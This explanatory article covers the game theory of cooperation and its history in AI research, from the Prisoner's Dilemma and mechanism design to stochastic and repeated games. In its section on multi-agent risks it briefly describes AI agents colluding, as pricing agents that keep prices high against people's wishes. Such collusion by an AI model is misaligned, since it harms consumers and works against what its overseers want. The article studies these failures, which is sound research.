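# Cooperation between AI agents: the economics and mathematics behind it and their adoption in AI research

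## What makes cooperation between self-interested agents difficult?

Researchers in economics, mathematics, biology, political science and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI) study cooperation. Much of this work uses game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Game theorists call such a situation a game and its participants players or agents. An agent can be a person, a firm, a computer program or anything else that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A strategy is an agent's plan for choosing its actions, and it may involve chance, such as flipping a coin to decide between two options. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent.

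AI researchers apply these ideas to programs that interact. Some are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The training is called "multi-agent" when several programs learn in the same environment. Other programs are language-model agents, in which a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, reads a description of the situation and chooses the actions. Both kinds usually act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal, and different principals want different things. Their agents can often find an arrangement that would leave everyone better off and still fail to reach it.

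### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example of such a failure is the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers both the same bargain. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a lesser charge. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

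*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, uses a version whose payoffs are small whole numbers. Two agents each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting means benefiting oneself at the other's expense. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the agent who chooses the row.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
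|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives an agent a payoff of 3 rather than 2 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other agent defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so an agent doesn't need to predict what the other will do. Game theorists call this strict dominance and say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating.

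Two agents who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2 each. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. But mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. An agent that switches to cooperation on its own drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, though not necessarily one that is good for the players.

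The table can be read more simply as a game in which a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other agent gains 2, and a defector does neither. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) states this "donation game" in general form, where a cooperator gives up *c* so that the other player gains *b*, and *b* is larger than *c*. Two cooperators then get *b* − *c* each, a lone cooperator gets −*c*, a lone defector gets *b*, and two defectors get 0. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the payoffs are 1, −1, 2 and 0. Adding 1 to each gives the table's 2, 0, 3 and 1 without changing how the actions compare.

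Only some Prisoner's Dilemmas reduce to a donation. The definition just requires that a lone defector gets the most, followed by mutual cooperators, mutual defectors and the lone cooperator. The donation form also requires that defecting brings the same extra payoff whatever the other player does. Theorists call this condition "equal gains from switching", and *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) uses it for part of its analysis. Here the extra payoff is always 1. Many authors also require that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. It does here, since an agent that alternates between 3 and 0 averages 1.5, while steady cooperation brings 2.

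The term "self-interested" is slightly misleading here, because an agent's payoff stands for everything it cares about, which may include the welfare of strangers. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and, on the simplest reading, places no value on cleaning the other town's. If both clean their streets, each fund's payoff is 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, because it values the other's donation too. But if one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. The funds therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma even though neither wants anything for itself.

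Strong concern for the other player can remove the dilemma. Suppose an agent in the running example values each unit the other agent receives at a fraction *w* of a unit of its own. By cooperating, it loses 1 unit and gains the equivalent of 2*w*, so it cooperates only if *w* is greater than one half. When the payoffs include that much concern, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### From common interest to pure conflict

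The difficulty of cooperation depends on how far the agents' interests agree. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed cooperative AI as a research field, arranges games along a range from common interest to pure conflict. In a common-interest game, whatever helps one agent helps all of them. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road want to both keep left or both keep right, and neither minds which. They may still collide if they have no convention, but neither has a reason to deceive the other. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so cooperation is impossible. The games in between are mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these, because both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each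 would most like to defect while the other cooperates.

Pure conflict is rare among possible games. Dafoe and colleagues consider the smallest interesting case, two players with two actions each, and keep only each player's ranking of the four outcomes. That leaves 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player nearly always creates more common interest, since at least two of the three can usually gain by working together, even if only against the third. Common-interest games can be technically hard, but companies have commercial reasons to solve them. For example, a warehouse operator loses money when its robots get in one another's way. *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work in the area, says the field concentrates on mixed motives partly because companies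 have this incentive to solve common-interest games, and partly because most real interactions involve mixed motives.

Some game theorists think the Prisoner's Dilemma is the wrong model of cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, among others, for the objection that a game with no cooperative equilibrium poses no problem that rational players could solve. On this view a better model is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, and then each gets 4. Either can hunt hare instead and be sure of 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0.

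The stag hunt has two equilibria in which the hunters do not randomise, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. In each, neither hunter gains by switching alone. Both prefer the stag equilibrium and neither is tempted to cheat, but doubt about what the other will do can still prevent them from cooperating. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects a payoff of 4*p* from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, and so should hunt stag only if *p* is above three quarters. If each thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, both will choose hare, even though both would be better off hunting stag together.

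Self-interested players will not cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma as it stands, however clever they are. Cooperation requires changing the game, for instance by having the same agents meet again or by adding rules that alter the payoffs. These changes often turn it into something like a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium but mutual defection remains one too.

### Larger groups

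A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the two-player case. For larger groups, the usual example is the public goods game, which economists have long used in experiments. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, three agents start with 1 unit each and either keep it or put it into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and all three agents receive equal shares, whether or not they contributed.

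| How many of the other two contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.5 | 2 |
| One | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |

A unit in the pool becomes 1.5 units, of which the contributor gets back only 0.5. Keeping the unit is better by 0.5 in every row, so in the only equilibrium nobody contributes and everybody ends with 1. If all three contributed, everybody would end with 1.5. The same conflict arises whenever the growth factor is greater than 1, so that contributions help the group, but smaller than the number of agents, so that a contributor gets back less than it put in. With the same factor of 1.5 and thirty agents, a contributor would get back 0.05 of its unit. Tewolde and colleagues mention Wikipedia and open-source software as goods of this kind, since people can use them without having helped to make them.

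In some group problems, self-interested agents do have reason to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an election in which 25 supporters of a proposal need 13 votes to carry it. A supporter who knows that exactly twelve others will vote has good reason to cast the deciding ballot, so a turnout of thirteen is an equilibrium. But this depends on the supporters knowing a good deal about one another. If they have little idea how many others will vote, each can reason that one more vote will probably be either useless or unnecessary, and staying home again looks better.

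### The Traveler's Dilemma

Such problems can persist even if developers succeed at alignment, that is, at making each AI system pursue what people want. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and people care only about this overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if both chose the same level.

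| Agent 1's level | Agent 2's level | Overall quality | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If both agents are at the same level above 0, an agent that drops one step loses 1 in quality but gains 2 in bonus, for a net gain of 1. Its partner loses 3. The partner can recover part of this loss by dropping one step too, but then both agents are at a lower shared level and have the same incentive to drop again. The best level depends on what the partner chooses: the best reply to 7 is 6, and the best reply to 4 is 3. However, level 7 never does better than level 6 and sometimes does worse, so a rational agent will not choose it. Once both agents have ruled out 7, they can rule out 6 in favor of 5 for the same reason, and so on until only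 0 remains. At 0, neither agent can go lower, and an agent that raised its level alone would see its payoff fall from 2 to 0. Both agents choosing 0 is the only equilibrium, and it is the worst possible result for the people who use the service.

The agents' aims are close to the human one, since no payoff is ever more than 4 away from the overall quality. This may not seem close on a scale that ends at 7, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that adding more levels brings the agents as near to perfect alignment as one likes. With levels up to 1,000 and the same bonus, the agents' payoffs differ from the human objective by at most 0.4 per cent of the scale, and the only equilibrium is still 0. The game can also be interpreted as one in which each agent is perfectly aligned with a different group of people, and the two groups want slightly different things. Under either interpretation, a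 developer could examine each agent separately, find almost nothing wrong, and still get a terrible outcome from the pair.

The example proves that this can happen, but not how often it will. Agents gain by undercutting each other only because half the bonus is worth more than one step of quality. If the bonus were below 2, an agent that dropped from 7 to 6 would lose by it, and both choosing 7 would be an equilibrium. The danger arises when agents can gain an edge through many small sacrifices of quality, each worth less than the edge it brings.

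The economist Kaushik Basu devised the Traveller's Dilemma in 1994 to challenge his profession's idea of rational behaviour. In the story that gives the game its name, an airline has damaged two travellers' identical antiques and asks each traveller to name a price from $2 to $100. It pays both the lower price, but if the prices differ, it adds $2 for the traveller who named the lower one and deducts $2 from the other. The only equilibrium is for both to name $2. If they could choose only between $2 and $3, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

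People rarely play the equilibrium. In *The Traveler's Dilemma*, published in Scientific American, Basu reports that 51 members of the Game Theory Society played the original game and 45 of them picked a single number. Of those 45, three chose 2, the equilibrium, while ten chose 100 and 23 chose a number from 95 to 99. Monica Capra and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with a range of 80 to 200 cents, in which students chose 180 on average when the bonus was 5 cents and 120 when it was 80 cents. Over repeated rounds, choices fell towards 80 when the bonus was large and rose towards 200 when it was small, although the formal analysis is the same in both cases.

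For people, then, a small conflict of interest did much less damage than the theory predicts, and interests in Conitzer and Oesterheld's example also conflict only slightly. But this finding may not extend to software. Basu suspects that altruism, social habit and faulty reasoning explain most of the high numbers. A program that learns only from its own payoff need not have any of these, and Conitzer and Oesterheld state that typical learning algorithms of this kind would end up at 0.

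### Two branches of game theory

All the games so far assume that nobody can enforce an agreement. If a court would punish any breach, the two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma would sign a contract to cooperate and get 2 each. A promise without enforcement would not change their incentives, since an agent that has promised to cooperate still gains 1 by defecting.

Nash's 1951 paper distinguished non-cooperative games from cooperative ones. His non-cooperative theory assumes that each player acts independently, "without collaboration or communication with any of the others." In a cooperative game, players may communicate and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces their agreements. Cooperative game theory therefore assumes that groups can make the binding agreements that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot, and studies which coalitions will form and what they will do.

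Research on cooperative AI draws mostly on non-cooperative game theory, and Conitzer and Oesterheld, who use it themselves, call the terminology confusing. Cooperative game theory assumes enforceable agreements, so it cannot explain how agents come to cooperate when nobody can enforce one. Programs that belong to different companies or countries may well meet in that position. Even where a court or a platform could enforce agreements, researchers can include it in the game as a set of rules and then check whether self-interested agents would accept those rules and keep to them.

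## How did the economics of cooperation enter AI research?

For decades most AI researchers studied a single program working in a world with no other agents. During the 1970s and 1980s, researchers in distributed AI began to connect programs so that they could solve problems together. They needed a way to divide the work, and some took one from commerce. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) proposed that programs negotiate over tasks much as firms negotiate over contracts. A program with a task to hand out announces it, programs that might be able to do it submit bids, and the first program chooses one of the bidders. All the programs belonged to one system and served one goal, so none had a reason to exaggerate how much work a task would take or to refuse a task it could do best.

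Five years later, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, pointed out that virtually everyone in distributed AI assumed that the agents' goals were identical or at least did not conflict. They called this the "benevolent agent assumption". A benevolent agent shares its information and carries out tasks that others request. The assumption makes sense for programs that one team builds for one purpose. It fails when an automated secretary has to arrange a meeting with the secretary of someone who prefers another day, or when robot vehicles from two allied armies meet while following different orders. The agents' interests then conflict, but seldom completely, so both could gain from a compromise, which existing methods had no way to find.

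### Deals between agents with different goals

Rosenschein and Genesereth wanted to build agents that could reach agreements, and they borrowed the payoff matrix, a table of payoffs, from game theory. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already run tournaments between programs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but he wanted to learn about cooperation among people and animals.

In their model, each agent submits both a list of outcomes it would accept and a fallback action. If the lists share an outcome, the agents must carry it out, and if they share several, a neutral arbiter picks which one. If they share none, each agent takes its fallback action.

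The procedure leads to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs of the running example, each agent's fallback is to defect, which guarantees it at least 1. Each agent lists the outcome in which it alone defects, since that would give it 3 and listing it does no harm. Neither lists the outcome in which it alone cooperates, since that would give it 0. An agent that knows the other is rational can therefore work out that its favourite outcome will not be on the other's list. If it lists nothing else, both agents will fall back on defecting and get 1 each. If it also lists mutual cooperation, it gets 2 if the other agent does too, and loses nothing otherwise. Both agents therefore list mutual cooperation, and it becomes the deal.

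This proof relies mainly on binding promises, because Rosenschein and Genesereth assumed that no agent could accept the deal and then defect. They contributed a procedure by which two programs can find a deal and a precise statement of what each must believe about the other. They complained that game theorists often left such things to common sense. For example, two game theorists had assumed that players will choose an outcome if it is the only equilibrium that cannot be improved on for everyone. Although a person may find that choice obvious, a programmer has to specify the reasoning that leads an agent to it.

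In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, Rosenschein lists the later borrowings that his own group made and describes most of them as firsts for AI.

| Year | Idea | What it offered to designers of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Payoff matrix | A way to describe partly conflicting goals |
| 1989 | Mechanism design | Rules under which self-interested agents produce a desired outcome |
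| 1991 | Clarke tax | A charge for the loss that an agent's stated wishes impose on others, so that lying about them does not pay |
| 1991 | Focal points | A way to coordinate without communication, by choosing the option that stands out |
| 1993 | Coalitions | Ways for agents to form groups and share what the groups earn |

Mechanism design was probably the most important of these. Mechanism designers start from the outcome they want and look for rules, called a mechanism, that will lead self-interested agents to produce it, whereas game theorists usually take a game as given and ask how people will play it. This suited engineers, who could not control what other companies' agents wanted but could often agree on rules for their interactions.

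Such rules have to deal with lying. Suppose two agents each have a list of jobs and can save effort by redistributing them. Each agent has to declare its jobs, and might get a better share by hiding one or inventing one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation* (1993), showed that whether lying helps depends on how the work of separate jobs combines. In some settings, an extra job never adds more work to a list than it would to part of that list. Neither agent can then gain by lying if they consider only deals in which one of them does all the jobs, with a lottery to decide which. Under the weaker condition that doing two sets of jobs together takes no more work than doing them separately, an agent can often gain by inventing a job.

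### Markets and bargaining

During the 1990s other researchers borrowed the idea of a market to allocate resources among many programs without a central planner, who would have needed to know everything about every program. *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) treated the programs as consumers and producers in an artificial economy. Wellman named the system WALRAS after Léon Walras, the nineteenth-century economist who first described a system of connected markets in which every price balances supply and demand.

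WALRAS runs a separate auction for each good. Every agent submits a bid stating how much it would buy or sell at each possible price, assuming other prices stay the same. The auction calculates the price at which supply equals demand and posts it. A new price for one good may change how much agents would buy or sell of another, so they revise their bids until no bids change. Economists call this result a competitive equilibrium and had already proved that no agent can then do better without another doing worse. Wellman obtained this guarantee by adopting their theory. Each agent communicates only with the auctions for the goods it uses and needs no information about other agents.

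The process is guaranteed to settle down if a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for the others, a condition that fails for goods that agents use together. Agents must also treat prices as fixed, even when there are so few of them that one could move a price by trading less. Wellman noted that designers can program agents to behave this way. However, they can do this only for agents they control.

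Sandholm (1993), in *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations*, modelled dealings between real companies more closely. In Smith's protocol, programs bid for tasks, but Smith left open how they should decide on a bid. Sandholm had each agent calculate its marginal cost, the amount by which a task would raise its total costs. Suppose a delivery would add 10 to one haulage company's costs but only 6 to another's, whose lorry already passes nearby. If the first company pays the second 8 to make the delivery, both are better off by 2. Sandholm tested the method with real data in TRACONET, a system in which the dispatch centres of different companies exchanged deliveries automatically. The companies did not need a common goal, because each agreed only to exchanges that left it better off.

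In *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, Kraus (1997) applied bargaining theory to information servers in different regions that have to agree where to store new data sets. Each server wants the arrangement that suits its own clients, and no central authority can decide for them. Kraus adapted a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which the parties take turns making offers and lose something by delay. In Kraus's version, one server proposes an arrangement and the others accept it, reject it or withdraw from the talks. If any server rejects it and none withdraws, another server makes the next proposal. Kraus proved that simple strategies lead to efficient agreements without delay, and that the results are better than those of the fixed allocation rule then in use.

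The model had to be adapted before programs could use it. Game theorists take the players' payoffs as given, but Kraus had to construct them from storage costs, retrieval costs and distances between servers. The servers also had to find their strategies while running, because nobody knew the possible agreements until the data arrived. This required fast algorithms, which game theorists had not discussed. Kraus recommended this approach only for negotiations among a few self-interested agents.

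### Mechanism design on the Internet

As trade moved onto the Internet, economists began to see programs as a new subject for their theories. Critics had long objected that game theory assumes "hyper-rational" people. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, accepted the criticism but suggested that the assumption might suit software, which can calculate much better than people can. He thought software might be the most exciting practical application of game theory and mechanism design. His conjecture was about programs designed to calculate, and it does not obviously extend to language-model agents, which learn largely from text that people wrote.

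Varian also described a danger that human traders seldom face. An agent buying on its owner's behalf has to know the most its owner would pay, and a seller who discovers this figure can charge almost exactly that much. A trader can discover such a limit through bargaining, without breaking into the agent. If a selling agent accepts any offer above its owner's minimum price, a buyer can start at zero and raise its offer a little at a time until the agent accepts, paying barely more than the minimum. Varian's remedy was to use mechanisms in which honesty is always an agent's best strategy, such as an auction whose winner pays the second-highest bid. Owners then have much less reason to fear that their agents will reveal these limits.

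Computer scientists came to the same theory from the opposite starting point. Designers of computer networks normally assumed that every machine would follow its instructions unless it was faulty or malicious. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001; first presented in 1999) argued that this assumption no longer held on the Internet, where machines belong to different owners and will probably do whatever benefits those owners. The paper credited distributed AI with introducing mechanism design to computing, which supports part of Rosenschein's account.

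One of Nisan and Ronen's examples is finding the cheapest route for a message through a network in which each link has a different owner. Only the owner knows what it costs to use a link, and an owner who expects to be paid the stated cost will overstate it. Nisan and Ronen instead pay the owner of each link on the chosen route the cost of the cheapest route that avoids the link, minus what the chosen route would cost if the link were free. Suppose a single link costing 4 connects two computers, and the cheapest alternative route costs 6. The link's owner receives 6 and makes a profit of 2. Stating a cost of 5 would not change the payment, and stating 7 would send the message by the other route, leaving the owner with no profit. If the link really cost 7, an owner who stated 5 would carry the message but lose 1. An owner therefore can't do better than to state the true cost, whatever the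 other owners do.

Nisan and Ronen also showed that economic theory was incomplete for their purposes. In some problems, a computer would take too long to find the best outcome. Engineers would normally accept an approximate answer, but replacing the exact calculation with an approximate one usually makes lying profitable again. In another problem, self-interested machines share out tasks so that all the work is finished as early as possible. Nisan and Ronen proved that no mechanism of their type can guarantee a finishing time below twice the best possible unless it makes some choices at random.

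### Stochastic games

The agents described so far followed strategies that a designer had worked out or calculated from a known model. Researchers in reinforcement learning wanted programs to discover good strategies for themselves, but their theory covered only a single learner. It assumed the environment obeys fixed rules, so an action's average results stay the same. When a second agent is also learning, its behaviour keeps changing, and what the first agent has learned may stop being true. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, say the classical framework is unsuitable for several learners for this reason.

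Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), adopted a model that game theorists usually call a stochastic game. It has these parts:

- a set of states, each describing a situation the agents may be in;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, based on the current state and everybody's actions;
- a rule that gives each agent's payoff, based on the same information.

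Each agent tries to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + δ*r*₁ + δ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀ is its payoff now, *r*₁ its payoff in the next round, and so on. The number δ, between 0 and 1, can be interpreted as the probability that the game continues for another round.

For example, two fishing fleets might choose each year how much to catch, where the state is the number of fish left. A large catch earns a fleet more this year but makes it more likely that both fleets will have fewer fish to catch next year. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the simple case with only one state, so the agents face the same payoff table every round. With only one agent, the model is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

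The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, as Farina explains in *Markov (aka stochastic) games* (2024). Littman learned only after publication how much was already known about them. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman recalls thinking of the model as an extension of Markov decision processes, which came later, in 1957. A standard method for solving those processes had been proved to work for stochastic games before the processes were invented.

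Littman tested the idea on a two-player football game on a four-by-five grid. Some agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state and learns to choose the best. Others used Littman's new method, minimax-Q, which assumes that the opponent will reply in the most damaging way. After a million steps of training, Littman froze each agent's strategy and trained a challenger to beat it. The two Q-learning agents won none of their games against their challengers, while the two minimax-Q agents won 35 and 37.5 per cent of theirs. Q-learning produces predictable strategies, and a clever defender can always block those in this game.

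### Why machine learning concentrated on pure conflict

The football game is a two-player zero-sum game, the usual mathematical model of pure conflict. Littman acknowledged that considering only such games made it impossible to study cooperation. According to the retrospective, Littman wanted to include games with other payoffs but could not work out anything concrete before the deadline. Those games turned out to be far harder than expected, and 25 years later Littman still doubted whether they could be "meaningfully solved".

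In zero-sum games, a learner doesn't have to predict what others will do, which is the hardest part of dealing with them. A player can look for the strategy with the best worst-case result, which can be found efficiently with a standard technique, linear programming. If both players do this, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. There may be several equilibria, but each player can follow any of them without knowing which one the other has chosen. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that these convenient properties explain why such games received so much attention.

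None of this carries over to mixed-motive games. A hunter in the stag hunt who prepares for the worst will always hunt hare and never get the better outcome. If one hunter follows the stag equilibrium and the other the hare equilibrium, the first gets nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, preparing for the worst means defecting. A method that works very well in chess can therefore prevent agents from cooperating in these games.

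The most famous successes of AI in games came in backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are all games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues analysed citations to find out whether research as a whole leaned the same way. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers into common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict, then counted how often papers in different fields cited each group. When machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cited multi-agent papers, around 10 to 15 per cent of those citations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research.

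Dafoe and colleagues call their keyword method a "rough proxy". By this measure, machine learning gave games of pure conflict several times as much weight as neighbouring fields did, though even in machine learning the great majority of these citations went to something else. Some of the research on pure conflict was also useful for studying other games. For example, researchers developed a method called counterfactual regret minimisation for poker, and others later used it to improve results in mixed-motive games.

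### Cooperation as a research programme

By 2020, researchers in deep reinforcement learning had also begun to study teamwork and social dilemmas. Dafoe and colleagues proposed combining this work with research on cooperation from economics, political science and other fields. They organised the programme around four capabilities and illustrated them with self-driving cars.

*Understanding* means knowing what other agents want, believe and can do. A car needs to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. *Communication* includes finding a common language and dealing with possible deception. A car might warn the cars behind it about debris, but the warning helps only if they can interpret it and have reason to believe it. *Commitment* means making a promise that others can rely on. A driver may be willing to let another car cross the lane, but not if that car is going to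 stay there. *Institutions* are the rules and structures around the agents, from informal norms to legal systems. A city could use road charges to reduce congestion that no driver can reduce alone.

Economists had long studied all four, and Kraus had argued for research on mixed motives in AI more than twenty years earlier. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged this and described their proposal as a bet that researchers in separate fields would make more progress by working on a shared problem. They also argued for starting early, because cooperation often depends on conventions and institutions that are hard to change once established, and the first widely used AI agents could entrench poor ones.

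The proposal led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, according to a summary of the paper by Dafoe and colleagues. In 2023 Conitzer and Oesterheld set out a more mathematical agenda. They argued that game theory would need to change as well, because it was developed mainly for people and organisations. A program can be copied exactly, and another agent may be able to read its code or simulate it before deciding what to do. These differences create problems that economists rarely had to consider, but also new ways to cooperate.

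Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the foundation, turned to what could go wrong. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two cars that both want to avoid a collision swerve to the same side |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Both agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
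| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people do not want them to | Sellers' pricing agents keep prices high |

Including collusion is a change from early work in distributed AI, where researchers wanted as much cooperation as they could get. Hammond and colleagues also describe seven conditions that can contribute to these failures. Some are familiar from economics, such as private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments. Others come from the study of networks and complex systems. For instance, a small error may spread from agent to agent, or agents that adapt to one another may enter a feedback loop. The taxonomy classifies possible failures but does not estimate how common each will be.

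Hammond and colleagues thought researchers had neglected these risks partly because groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025. Most worked in controlled settings such as automated warehouses, although some already traded assets worth millions of dollars. Developers had also not solved the simpler problem of making one system safe, and they tested each system in isolation.

By 2026, companies were deploying language-model agents in large teams, and this changed what researchers needed to know. Rosenschein and Genesereth could specify how their agents would reason about a deal, but a developer who builds on a large language model has to find out by experiment how it has already learned to deal with others. Tewolde and colleagues' *CoopEval* therefore places existing models in social dilemmas and tests which added rules lead them to cooperate. Thousands of agents running on the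 same model may also make the same mistake at once, and researchers cannot learn what they will do together by testing one agent alone.

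## When does repeated dealing make cooperation rational?

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent always gets 1 more by defecting. In a repeated game, where the same two agents play many times and remember earlier rounds, an agent that defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. This possible loss can make cooperation rational without a court, a contract or any concern for the other agent, as long as the agents care enough about future payoffs.

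How much repeated dealing matters depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows. An agent that gets a payoff of 1 in every round expects a total of 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). This is also the expected number of rounds, which is two if δ is 0.5 and ten if δ is 0.9.

### Grim trigger

An agent that follows grim trigger cooperates until anyone defects, then defects forever. Suppose agent B follows this strategy in the running example, and agent A is deciding what to do.

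If A always cooperates, it gets 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). If A defects now, it gets 3 in this round. B will defect in every later round, so A can do no better than defect as well and get 1 each time, which adds δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore pays when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. A gains nothing by waiting to defect, because it would face the same comparison in every round.

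B's threat is also credible, because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by going back to cooperation alone. Two agents who follow grim trigger are therefore in a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that their strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach and don't depend on empty threats.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the condition for any Prisoner's Dilemma as δ ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the running example both gains are 1, so *g* is 1 and the threshold is 1/2. If a lone defector got 2.5 instead of 3, *g* would be 1/2 and the threshold would fall to 1/3.

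*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) discusses a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same threshold. When δ is below 1/2, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round, but as soon as δ reaches 1/2, many others appear.

Cooperation also requires that the agents do not know which round will be the last. If they know they will play exactly 100 rounds, both defect in round 100 because there is no future to protect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet people often cooperate in long games with a known end. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss an explanation by the economist David Kreps and others: if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other always reciprocates, even a selfish player may cooperate for a while to pass as someone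 who does. The backward reasoning also fails in some other games. In a repeated stag hunt, where a single round has two equilibria, the hunters could agree to hunt stag in the last round if both had behaved well until then, and to hunt hare otherwise.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger supports steady cooperation, but many other patterns of behaviour can also be equilibria of a repeated game. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, describes which average payoffs are possible in equilibrium when δ is close enough to 1, subject to two limits.

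- **Feasibility:** the agents must be able to produce the payoffs with the actions they have, including by taking turns.
- **A guaranteed minimum:** each agent must get more than it could secure if all the others did their best to hold its payoff down. In the running example this minimum is 1, since an agent that defects never gets less.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a version of the folk theorem with simple punishments. If anyone departs from the agreed pattern, all the players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the single-round game. This threat can support any feasible outcome that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it covers the folk theorem's whole range, because mutual defection holds each player to the lowest payoff the other can force on them.

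In some games, players can push an offender's payoff below what it would get in any single-round equilibrium only by hurting themselves, which gives them a reason to abandon a permanent punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin solved this for two players by limiting the punishment to a set number of rounds and restarting it if either player fails to carry it out. For three or more players, their solution also includes a reward for those who punish, which is possible in all but a few unusual games.

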